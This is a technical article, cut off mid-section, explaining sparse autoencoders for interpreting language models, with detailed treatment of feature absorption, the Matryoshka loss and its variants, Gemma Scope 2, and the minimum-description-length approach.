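# Matryoshka and minimum-description-length sparse autoencoders

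## Sparse autoencoders and why larger dictionaries lose general features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each vector of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a learned list, called the dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to a concept a person can understand. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by what its parts compute. Researchers have built SAEs for language models of very different sizes, up to GPT-4. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes one trained on GPT-4 with 16 million dictionary entries.

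A longer dictionary has room for more concepts and reconstructs the network's activity more accurately, but it also tends to damage the general concepts that a shorter dictionary contained. For example, an entry for punctuation marks is replaced by separate entries for commas and full stops, or an entry for words beginning with E stops responding to one particular word. To address this, Matryoshka SAEs require nested parts of one dictionary to reconstruct the activity on their own, and minimum-description-length SAEs (MDL-SAEs) favour the dictionary that needs the fewest bits. Both are meant to correct a flaw in the ordinary training objective, which uses the number of directions in use as a stand-in for how understandable they are.

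### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In some layers, each number is the output of one artificial neuron. Interpreting these neurons one at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

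A likely cause is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. On their account, each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by its strength. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore store far more concepts than it has dimensions. However, the concepts then interfere, because a concept that is present also produces a weak signal for every other concept whose direction overlaps with its own. Interference matters little if concepts are rare, since two rare ones seldom occur together. One of the toy networks had two dimensions in which to represent five concepts. When the concepts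 occurred densely, the network represented the two most important and dropped the other three. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

If large networks work this way, the concepts are present in the activation but do not line up with individual neurons, so researchers have to find the directions that represent them.

### The encoder, the decoder and the sparsity rule

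An SAE looks for them with two linear maps and one nonlinear function:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, a vector of *n* numbers, and *m* is the size of the dictionary, usually much larger than *n*. The encoder multiplies $\mathbf{x}$ by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. The output is a list of *m* non-negative numbers $f_i(\mathbf{x})$. The decoder multiplies each $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ by its direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, the *i*-th column of the decoder matrix, and sums the products to give the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Bricken and colleagues applied this scheme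 to a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions.

A latent is one unit of the SAE, with its activation value and decoder direction. A feature is the concept that researchers hope the latent represents. Earlier papers used "feature" for both. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) separate the two terms in *A is for Absorption*. The distinction matters because their main finding is that a latent can look like a feature on inspection and still fail to track it. The definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, a property humans can understand, and a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They worked with the third without committing to it.

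Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \underbrace{\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}_{\text{reconstruction error}} + \underbrace{\lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))}_{\text{sparsity penalty}}$$

The first part is the reconstruction error. It rarely determines a unique solution on its own, because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can usually write the same activation in infinitely many ways. The second part, $S$, penalises solutions that use many latents, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of active latents (those with values above zero) per input.

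L0 is awkward to minimise because a count does not change smoothly and so gives no gradient. The early SAEs, including those of Bricken and colleagues, instead penalise the L1 norm, which is the sum of the latent values. This penalty pushes every active latent towards zero, so the reconstruction systematically understates how strongly a feature is present. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) shows that the penalty can also be halved without changing the output, by halving all the latent values and doubling the length of the decoder directions. The usual precaution is to fix every decoder direction at length one.

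Newer designs separate the choice of which latents are active from the estimate of how strong they are. Gao and colleagues use TopK, which keeps the *k* largest latent values for each input and sets the rest to zero. L0 is then *k* by construction, and the loss needs no sparsity penalty. But a fixed *k* gives a simple input as many latents as a complex one. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) apply the limit to a whole batch instead of each input. For *B* inputs, BatchTopK keeps the *B* × *k* largest values across the batch. In their tests, some tokens received a single latent and others more than 80. Because the latents kept for one input depend on the other inputs in its batch, they replace the rule after training with a fixed threshold, equal to the smallest value kept in each batch, averaged over many batches.

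Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta$, leaves values above $\theta$ unchanged and sets the rest to zero. They penalise L0 directly. Because L0 has no useful gradient, they estimate how the average loss would change if the threshold moved slightly.

These rules differ in how well they reconstruct and how easy they are to tune. They all reward using fewer active latents at a given error, but this does not necessarily make the latents intelligible. As an extreme case, Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that an infinitely wide SAE with *k* = 1 could reconstruct perfectly by having one latent for every possible activation, yet it would reveal no structure.

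### Splitting, absorption and composition

Real dictionaries tend toward that extreme but stop well short of it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways this happens.

In feature splitting, several specific latents replace a general one as the dictionary grows. A small SAE may have one latent for punctuation marks, while a larger one has separate latents for full stops, commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. Each specific decoder direction still contains the general direction, but you can't see it from which latents fire. Splitting is not always harmful. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L", and both were easy to identify.

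Feature absorption is harder to notice. The general latent survives but stops firing on cases that a more specific latent has taken over. The example of Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues is a latent that activates on all tokens beginning with E except the word "elephant". Anyone who inspected its strongest activations would label it "starts with E" and would be wrong about elephants. (The word has a second use. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, apply it to a shared parent direction that replaces its children.)

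Splitting and absorption both require a hierarchy, in which a child feature occurs only when its parent does, but feature composition requires only that features occur together. For example, "red" and "triangle" are independent features, but an SAE may represent them with one latent for "red triangle". With four colours and four shapes, an SAE could use eight separate latents, two of which activate for each coloured shape, or sixteen combined latents, only one of which activates.

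### Why sparsity rewards absorption

The elephant case can be worked through with made-up frequencies. Suppose "starts with E" holds for 10% of tokens and "elephant" for 1%, so that 9% of tokens start with E and are not elephants. If each feature has its own latent, the 9% activate one latent and the 1% activate two:

$$0.09 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 2 = 0.11 \text{ active latents per token.}$$

Now let the elephant latent's decoder direction carry the "starts with E" direction as well, and let the general latent stay silent on elephants. Every token in question activates exactly one latent:

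$$0.09 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.10.$$

The reconstruction is identical in both cases, but the code is now sparser, and no term in the objective penalizes the loss of the general feature.

Chanin and colleagues prove a graded version of this for the L1 penalty. Let $\mathbf{f}_1$ be the parent direction and $\mathbf{f}_2$ the child direction, perpendicular and of length one, and let $\delta$ between 0 and 1 be the degree of absorption. The parent latent's encoder reads $\mathbf{f}_1 - \delta\mathbf{f}_2$ and the child latent's decoder writes $\mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\mathbf{f}_1$. On an elephant token the parent latent takes the value $1-\delta$ and the child latent the value 1, and together they write

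$$(1-\delta)\mathbf{f}_1 + (\mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\mathbf{f}_1) = \mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2,$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. With $p_{11}$ the frequency of parent and child together and $p_{10}$ that of the parent alone, the expected L1 penalty is proportional to $p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$. For the elephant numbers it falls in a straight line from 0.11 at $\delta = 0$ to 0.10 at $\delta = 1$. So gradient descent has a downhill path all the way from two clean latents to full absorption, whereas L0 drops only at the end of it, when the parent latent finally reaches zero.

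In the proof, the child's decoder direction grows longer as $\delta$ rises, which the usual length-one constraint forbids. Under that constraint, the elephant latent has to fire at $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ to write both components, and the penalty at full absorption is about 0.104. Absorption still saves some penalty, though less than before, and the penalty still falls throughout as $\delta$ rises.

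TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty to reduce, but they also encourage absorption. If an elephant token needs one latent instead of two, the SAE can use the freed place in its budget to represent something else in the activation, which improves reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on twelve synthetic features, one of which was a child of another, and saw clear absorption between the two.

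Dictionary size matters because each of these savings takes up a dictionary entry. The elephant latent saves 0.01 active latents per token, which is the frequency of the word "elephant", and a latent for "engine" or "evening" would save the frequency of that word. If the dictionary grows until every word beginning with E has its own latent, these words contribute 0.20 to the average number of active latents per token while the general latent is intact. If each word's latent instead includes the general latent's direction, they contribute 0.10, and the general latent never fires because absorption has become complete splitting.

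A small dictionary cannot do this. If it has room for only one latent here, one for "starts with E" helps on a tenth of all tokens and one for "elephant" on a hundredth, so reducing the error favours the general latent. A small dictionary also favours separate latents for features such as colour and shape, because ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate latents but 100 combined ones. However, a dictionary that is too small has its own distortion, feature hedging, in which a latent mixes in parts of correlated features.

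Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues traced the process in SAEs of increasing size, using a four-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. At 300 latents, one latent fired consistently on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". At 1,000 latents, its closest counterpart did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. The model may well treat "Lily" as a female name, but the active latents no longer show this. The loss matters more if the model itself uses the general concept, because an analyst tracing the computation then has to follow many name-specific latents to recover one idea.

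### How researchers found absorption

Chanin and colleagues found absorption while testing SAE latents as classifiers. They chose a task with indisputable answers, identifying the first letter of a word. They gave a language model, Gemma-2-2B, a few worked examples ("tartan has the first letter: T") followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples, on these activations. They then searched for the latent that best matched each probe, using SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind.

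No SAE did as well as the probes. Sparser SAEs tended to have letter latents that were nearly always right when they fired but missed many words, while the latents in less sparse SAEs tended to miss fewer words but fire wrongly more often.

The explanation came from one of the misses by latent 6510, in a layer-3 SAE with an L0 of 59. This latent looked like a "starts with S" detector and had an F1 score of 0.81, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of true cases it catches. It fired on a run of S-words but not on "short", even though the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fired instead. Its decoder direction had only about a fifth of latent 6510's alignment with the "starts with S" probe, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly the same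 amount along the probe's direction.

Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model relied on that contribution by setting latents to zero one at a time and measuring how far the model's preference for the correct letter fell. For "short", latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 before repeating the test, the effect was no longer significant, which rules out some other part of the latent as the cause.

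Chanin and colleagues found the cause in a synthetic experiment. They built data from four perpendicular features and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. They then made a single change, so that the second feature occurred only with the first. The first latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's direction absorbed the first feature. When the first feature also varied in strength, the effect was milder, and the first latent still fired very weakly when the second feature was present.

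They then counted absorbed words across hundreds of SAEs. A word counts as absorbed if no letter latent fires on it, the probe classifies it correctly, and a single other latent aligned with the probe has clearly the largest effect in the zeroing test. The share of absorbed words rose with dictionary size and with sparsity, and absorption appeared in every language-model SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs for a second model, Llama 3.2 1B. They acknowledge that the count is probably too low, since it ignores weak firing and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops at layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because in later layers the model has already moved the letter information to another token. A later version of the score became a standard benchmark, and *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses the first-letter set-up.

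Choosing a different size or sparsity level reduced the problem but didn't remove it. This is expected, because as long as "elephant" implies "starts with E", merging them lowers the sparsity penalty. A remedy has to change the training objective. One recent attempt, *C$^{2}$R* (2026), attributes the problem to objectives that score the sparsity of each input separately, and adds a term that encourages consistent use of latents across inputs.

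The elephant example suggests two other ways to change the objective. First, the general latent can be inactive on elephants only because the elephant latent is always there to supply the missing direction. The Matryoshka loss specifies which latents must reconstruct the input without help from the others. Second, the merged code gets a lower penalty only because L0 counts every active latent equally and ignores the size of the dictionary. The description-length criterion addresses what else a good dictionary should keep small besides the number of active latents.

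## How the Matryoshka loss trains nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE has the same encoder, decoder and sparsity rule as an ordinary SAE and differs only in its loss. Its latents have a fixed order, and a prefix is the first *m* latents used alone. The loss measures how well several prefixes each reconstruct the activation. Each prefix contains all the shorter ones, so the dictionaries are nested like the Russian dolls the method is named after. If an early latent leaves out part of the activation that a later one reconstructs, every prefix that ends between the two reconstructs the activation less well, which raises the loss.

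### The loss and one training step

Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the chosen set of prefix lengths, the longest of which is the full dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| \mathbf{x} - \Big( \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i \Big) \Big\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The inner bracket is the usual reconstruction, using only the first *m* latents. The auxiliary term, from Gao and colleagues, keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive. As in any BatchTopK SAE, there is no sparsity penalty. If $\mathcal{M}$ contains only the full dictionary size, the formula reduces to the ordinary BatchTopK SAE loss.

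Their main SAEs, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, have 65,536 latents and five prefix lengths. Each training step takes a batch of 2,048 activations, and the encoder computes all the latent values for each activation in a single pass. BatchTopK then keeps the largest 81,920 of about 134 million values, an average of 40 active latents per token. It selects once over the whole dictionary, so no prefix has its own quota of active latents.

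The decoder then works in stages. It starts from the bias and adds the contribution of the first 2,048 latents, which gives the first reconstruction and the first squared error. It adds the contribution of the next 4,096 latents to this total, which gives the reconstruction from the first 6,144 and the second error. After the fifth stage, the total is the ordinary full reconstruction. The loss is the sum of the five errors, and gradient descent adjusts all the weights to reduce it.

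| Prefix length | Latents added at this stage | Error terms that include them |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 5 |
| 6,144 | 4,096 | 4 |
| 14,336 | 8,192 | 3 |
| 30,720 | 16,384 | 2 |
| 65,536 | 34,816 | 1 |

The last column determines what each latent learns from. Write $\mathbf{r}_k$ for the part of the activation that the *k*-th prefix fails to reconstruct. Leaving the auxiliary term aside, the derivative of the loss with respect to the value of an active latent *i* in group *g* is

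$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i} = -2 \sum_{k=g}^{5} \mathbf{r}_k \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$$

Training therefore adjusts latents in the first group to reduce the reconstruction errors of all five prefixes, and latents in the last group to reduce only the error of the full dictionary. A short prefix, like a small dictionary, favours general features, so these tend to end up in the early groups.

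Activity is also concentrated in the early latents. Bussmann and colleagues trained another SAE with 36,864 latents, of which an average of 32 were active per token. About 22 of those 32 were among the first 2,304 latents, a sixteenth of the dictionary.

### What happens to the elephant latent

Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the direction for "starts with E" and $\mathbf{c}$ the direction for "elephant", where both are unit vectors and perpendicular to each other. If we ignore everything else in the activation, an elephant token has activation $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$ and any other word beginning with E has activation $\mathbf{p}$. Suppose the general latent is in the first group and the elephant latent is in the last. The full dictionary reconstructs an elephant token perfectly with or without absorption.

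The first four prefixes contain the general latent and lack the elephant latent. If the general latent fires on the elephant token, each of these prefixes leaves an error of

$$\|\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c} - \mathbf{p}\|^2 = 1,$$

and if it stays silent, each leaves

$$\|\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}\|^2 = 2.$$

The hole now adds one unit of squared error in each of four prefixes. With elephants on 1% of tokens, that averages 0.04 per token.

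Absorption still saves one active latent per elephant token, so the outcome depends on how the objective trades active latents against error. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, absorption lowers the penalty by $\lambda$ and raises the error by the number of prefixes that separate the two latents. An ordinary SAE uses a latent of strength 1 only if $\lambda$ is below 1, since otherwise the penalty exceeds the error that the latent removes. At any such $\lambda$, a single separating prefix is enough for absorption to increase the total loss. BatchTopK has no $\lambda$, but it fills the freed place with another latent, which would have to remove more error than absorption adds. That will seldom happen, because BatchTopK keeps the largest values and the added latent is the weakest of those kept.

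A shallow hole adds less error than a deep one. If the general latent fires at $1-\delta$ on elephants, the error in a separating prefix is $1+\delta^2$, so a hole of depth 0.1 adds only 0.01. The hole lowers an L1 penalty in proportion to $\delta$, so training with L1 can leave a small hole in place. BatchTopK counts active latents regardless of their values, so a partial hole doesn't reduce the count.

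The protection also depends on where the two latents are in the dictionary. If they are in the same group, no prefix separates them, and the loss favors absorption as much as in an ordinary SAE. In the published configuration, the last group holds more than half the dictionary, and a parent and child that are both in it are unprotected. If the elephant latent came before the general one, the prefix loss would encourage absorption instead of discouraging it, because a prefix with only the elephant latent leaves an error of 1 when that latent writes $\mathbf{c}$ and no error when it writes $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$.

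The general latent usually comes first because it removes 0.10 of squared error per token, compared with 0.02 for an elephant latent that writes both directions. But the order depends on how much reconstruction error each latent removes, and generality is only one source of that reduction. If the elephant component had strength 4 instead of 1, a latent that wrote both directions would remove 0.01 × (16 + 1) = 0.17 and would come first.

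Even without a hole, the short prefixes have an error of 1 on elephant tokens. The general latent can reduce this error by tilting slightly towards "elephant", which is a form of feature hedging.

The loss also has no term linking one latent's activity to another's, so a child latent can fire without its parent. The elephant latent can fire while the "starts with E" latent is silent, and the only penalty is any resulting reconstruction error. Training orders the groups but does not identify each latent's parent, so an analyst has to infer the parents from which latents fire together. Bussmann and colleagues did this for a series of ordinary SAEs of increasing size. They counted a latent in a larger SAE as the child of one in a smaller SAE if a scaled similarity between their activations, measured on the tokens where the child fired, exceeded 0.6. Some latents had several parents under this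 rule, but the published diagrams show only the closest one.

### Where the idea came from

Ordering a representation by cutting off its end is older than sparse autoencoders. In nested dropout, which Rippel and colleagues proposed in 2014, training randomly discards the later components of a representation, which pushes the important information into the earlier ones. Kusupati and colleagues introduced Matryoshka representation learning in 2022. It uses a short list of sizes and adds up the losses at all of them. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, write its loss for one labelled example as

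$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} c_m\, \mathcal{L}\big(\mathbf{W}^{(m)} F(\mathbf{x})_{1:m},\, y\big)$$

Here $F(\mathbf{x})$ is the vector that a network computes for the input, $\mathbf{W}^{(m)}$ is a separate linear classifier for the vector's first *m* numbers, *y* is the correct label and $c_m$ is the weight given to that size. The aim was to let a user with little computing power keep only the first part of the vector and still have a usable representation.

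The SAE version has no labels, so the target is the activation itself, and all prefixes share one decoder instead of each having its own linear map. Short prefixes were originally meant for users to deploy, but in a Matryoshka SAE they mainly serve to shape what the early latents learn, and most users will run the full dictionary.

Two versions of the Matryoshka SAE appeared under that name within about a week of each other in December 2024. Noa Nabeshima published the first. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) published the second in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* and said they had developed it independently. Nabeshima then became joint first author with Bussmann of the group's paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning.

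Nabeshima's version uses ten prefix lengths for every batch. One is always the full dictionary, so that the last latents get regular training. The other nine are redrawn each time from a truncated Pareto distribution, which produces many short prefixes and a few long ones. The joint paper uses this scheme for its experiment on synthetic data, where the Matryoshka SAE recovers parent features that an ordinary SAE captures only partially. The version by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda fixes the groups before training, and the joint paper uses fixed groups for Gemma-2-2B.

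Fixed groups and random prefixes protect different pairs of latents. Fixed groups separate a given parent and child in every batch or in none. Random prefixes can separate any pair, but only when a cut falls between the two latents, which is likely if they are far apart in the order and very unlikely if they are neighbours.

Nabeshima also reordered the latents at each batch, moving those that contributed most to the reconstruction towards the front. After rechecking, Nabeshima was no longer confident that this helped. Training without reordering reconstructed slightly better and recovered the synthetic features about as often. The fixed-group version never reorders, and its latents still end up sorted by group.

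### Which choices in the recipe matter

Bussmann and colleagues tested four changes to the method in runs of 200 million tokens, compared with 500 million for their main results.

The first was the weight of each prefix, which they made proportional to the number of latents the prefix adds instead of equal across prefixes. At the five published sizes, this rule would reduce the weight of the shortest prefix from a fifth to a thirty-second. The loss would then penalize a hole in a first-group latent, filled by a second-group latent, less than a sixth as much, because only the shortest prefix includes the first latent without the second. The reweighted SAEs did better than the equally weighted ones on cross-entropy loss, the error in the language model's next-token predictions when the reconstructions replace its real activations, and matched an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. But they had more absorption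 and did worse at spurious correlation removal, which tests whether deleting a few latents can rid a classifier of an unwanted cue such as gender. Bussmann and colleagues kept equal weights, on the grounds that the gap in cross-entropy closes anyway with more training, more active latents or larger dictionaries.

The number of groups had a similar effect. With three groups, the shortest prefix has 8,192 latents instead of 2,048, and the SAE preserved more of the language model's performance but scored worse on absorption and spurious correlation removal. With ten groups, the shortest prefix has only 384 latents. Absorption improved slightly, but the language model's performance fell considerably, and so did the scores for how well an automatic judge could explain the latents. Both experiments suggest a continuous tradeoff, with the ordinary SAE at one end, in which putting more weight on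 short prefixes reduces both absorption and fidelity. Five groups is a compromise, and Bussmann and colleagues do not consider the exact number critical.

Stopping gradients between groups had mixed results. In the standard recipe, errors from longer prefixes also adjust the early latents. The variant treats each partial reconstruction as a constant when the next group is added, so a latent learns only from the shortest prefix that contains it (the first term of the derivative above). This keeps later groups from disturbing the early, more general latents, and absorption scores did improve at low L0. However, the SAE preserved less of the language model's performance and did worse at spurious correlation removal and sparse probing, which tests whether one or a few latents suffice to classify a concept. The early latents evidently benefit from adapting to the later ones.

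The last experiment compared random prefixes with fixed ones in dictionaries of about 16,000 latents, with three, five and ten prefixes. The results were similar, but random prefixes did slightly worse at spurious correlation removal and sparse probing. Random prefixes may also complicate training across several processors, and Bussmann and colleagues chose fixed prefixes for both reasons.

Peter and Søgaard found the opposite, that random sampling improved their Matryoshka SAEs. The results may differ because they wanted a dictionary that a user can cut at any length, and fixed groups train only a few lengths. When they plotted activity against position in the dictionary, the fixed version had a plateau for each group, while the random version had most of its activity in the first latents. They also drew lengths uniformly instead of favouring short ones, so the two experiments tested different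 kinds of randomness.

### Cost, and cutting the dictionary after training

Nesting adds no parameters. The encoder runs once, and each decoder direction is added to the running total once, so training with five prefixes takes far less compute than training five SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues still report that training took about 50% longer with five prefixes, and the increase depends on the number of prefixes. With three prefixes and a decoder routine that skips inactive latents, Peter and Søgaard measured training steps about 1.25 times as long, and the overhead was smaller in sparser and larger SAEs.

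Researchers who want both general and specific latents have usually trained several SAEs of different sizes. If training compute grows in proportion to dictionary size, separate SAEs of the five published sizes would take about 1.8 times as much compute as the largest alone, compared with 1.5 times for the nested version. The saving is modest, but the analyst also gets a single dictionary instead of five unconnected ones.

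The early latents of a trained Matryoshka SAE also work on their own. During training, BatchTopK keeps only the largest activations across each batch, so a late latent can displace an early one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces BatchTopK, and each latent's activity depends only on the input and its own weights. A user can therefore delete every latent after, say, the first 2,304 without changing the activations of the rest.

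These smaller dictionaries are usable, though not the best available for their size. Bussmann and colleagues compared each of the five nested dictionaries in their 36,864-latent SAE with a separately trained BatchTopK SAE of the same size and sparsity. The separate SAEs explained more of the variance in the activations. The difference in how much the reconstructions harmed the language model's predictions shrank as the nested dictionaries included more groups.

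### Pruning an ordinary dictionary instead

Special training may be unnecessary if the only aim is to have smaller dictionaries. Peter and Søgaard call an SAE a progressive coder if its first *G* latents reconstruct well for any *G*, so that quality declines gradually as the dictionary shrinks. They compared Matryoshka training with pruning an existing SAE as ways to get a progressive coder.

Pruning works because the order of latents in an ordinary SAE is arbitrary. Each latent's value before the sparsity rule depends only on the input and its own encoder weights, so shuffling the latents along with their decoder directions doesn't change the output. One can therefore sort them by importance and keep the first *G*. Sorting by average squared activation gave better reconstructions than sorting by how often a latent fires. Average squared activation also falls steeply down the ranking, roughly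 following a power law with an exponent slightly below −1 over the middle of the range and dropping even faster among the least used latents, so cutting the end of the list loses little.

Peter and Søgaard trained Matryoshka and ordinary SAEs on layer 2 of Gemma-2-2B with 50 million tokens, a tenth as many as Bussmann and colleagues used in their main training run. The dictionaries had 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents and used TopK for sparsity. When they shortened a dictionary, they reduced the number of active latents in proportion. The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed better than the sorted ordinary one at every length, though the two were nearly equal at full size. Shortening a large SAE by either method gave results comparable to training a small one from scratch.

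The pruned dictionary was more interpretable. The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each latent from examples, then predicted the latent's activations on new text using only the explanation. Its predictions correlated better with the real activations for ordinary TopK latents than for Matryoshka latents. Within the Matryoshka SAE, the average correlation was 0.74 for the innermost dictionary and 0.57 for the outermost, so the weakness was mainly in the later latents. The Matryoshka SAE also scored slightly lower on a second test, in which the language model judged whether highlighted tokens activated a latent.

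This is a real drawback, but it is weak evidence about absorption. A latent for "starts with E, except elephant" can be easy to explain and predict, because elephants are rare in the test examples. Sorting cannot repair such a latent either, because it changes only the order of the latents. Pruning is therefore a low-compute substitute when the goal is a smaller dictionary, but it cannot recover general features that training has broken up.

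### A version for CLIP that nests by activity

A differently built objective goes by the same name. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into one shared vector space. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \alpha_i \,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_i\|_2^2$$

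where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i$ is the reconstruction from the $k_i$ most active latents, and $k_i$ runs through the powers of two up to the size of the dictionary. These levels also nest, since the four most active latents are always among the eight most active. With uniform weighting every $\alpha_i$ is 1. Reverse weighting sets $\alpha_i = h - i + 1$, which gives the levels with the fewest latents the most influence and produces a sparser code.

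This loss nests latents by how strongly they activate on each input, whereas the loss of Bussmann and colleagues nests them by their position in the dictionary. The same latent can be in the first level for one image and in the last for another, so no part of the dictionary has to reconstruct every input without the rest. The effect on absorption is also quite different. Suppose a level has only one place left for the elephant token's two features. Separate latents for "starts with E" and "elephant" leave a squared error of 1, because only one of them fits, while a single latent that writes both directions leaves no error. The merged latent therefore gives a lower loss at that level, as it would under an ordinary TopK loss.

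Zaigrajew and colleagues wanted to avoid two drawbacks of earlier sparsity rules, not to prevent absorption. An L1 penalty shrinks activations, and TopK fixes the number of active latents. After training with their objective, a user can apply TopK with any *k* or keep every latent with a positive value. Without TopK, the code is dense by the standards of language-model SAEs. In a dictionary of 6,144 latents with reverse weighting, about 1,050 (17%) were active on an average ImageNet image. Evidence about this objective therefore doesn't carry over to Matryoshka SAEs that nest parts of the dictionary, or vice versa.

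### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind trained its second public collection of SAEs with "a version of Matryoshka loss" because of the loss's record in reducing absorption, according to its *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 language models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The dictionaries have between about 16,000 and a million latents.

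The collection combines the loss with JumpReLU, which suits nested dictionaries because a latent's activity never depends on the others, even during training. But JumpReLU does not fix the number of active latents, so the loss needs a sparsity term. McDougall and colleagues penalise the squared distance from a target $L_0^\star$:

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\big(\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0 - L_0^\star\big)^2$$

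Here $\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$ is the number of active latents. Unlike the usual penalty, this one also rises when too few latents are active, which keeps the number near the chosen target. The coefficient $\lambda$ grows from zero over the first 50,000 steps, and the decoder directions have unit length throughout training. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, training starts from the SAE fitted to the corresponding base model and continues on the chat model's replies to real user prompts.

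A further penalty applies to latents that fire too often, and an aggressive version eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. This could work against the Matryoshka term, because short prefixes favour latents that are useful on many tokens, and the frequency penalty discourages the most common of these. The invented "starts with E" latent, active on 10% of tokens, would be exactly at that limit.

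In the trained SAEs, early latents fire much more often than later ones. Latents are not ordered strictly by frequency, and McDougall and colleagues did not expect them to be, because a latent's contribution depends on both how often it fires and how much error it removes each time.

They also assembled starting weights for their multi-layer SAEs from prefixes of the single-layer SAEs, because training a multi-layer SAE from scratch takes a lot of compute. At first this picked up the same concept repeatedly from different layers. They fixed this by working up from the earliest layer and excluding each chosen latent's closest match in every later layer.

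The technical paper does not give the prefix lengths or the weights of the Matryoshka term, so other researchers cannot reproduce that part of the training from the paper alone. Its evaluations include no comparison with SAEs trained without the term. Google DeepMind says on its *Gemma Scope* page that Matryoshka training helps find more useful concepts and resolve flaws in SAEs. McDougall and colleagues are more careful, listing whether Matryoshka SAEs resolve feature splitting as an open problem that their collection might help with.

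## How description length selects a dictionary

The Matryoshka loss leaves the sparsity rule unchanged. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes a different remedy, which is to measure the quality of a code by its description length instead of L0. The description length of an SAE is the number of bits needed to transmit a network's activations with it. Unlike L0, this measure accounts for the size of the dictionary, because specifying which latents are active takes more bits when the dictionary is wider.

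### Sending activations in two parts

Suppose a sender has a language model's activations for a large body of text, and a receiver wants to reconstruct them to within some error. The sender could transmit the raw numbers. With an SAE, the sender instead runs the encoder, transmits the latent activations for every token, and transmits the decoder once. The receiver never needs the encoder. Information theorists call this a two-part code, and its length is

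$$\text{DL}(\text{SAE}) = |\mathbf{f}|_{\text{bits}} + |\text{Dec}|_{\text{bits}}.$$

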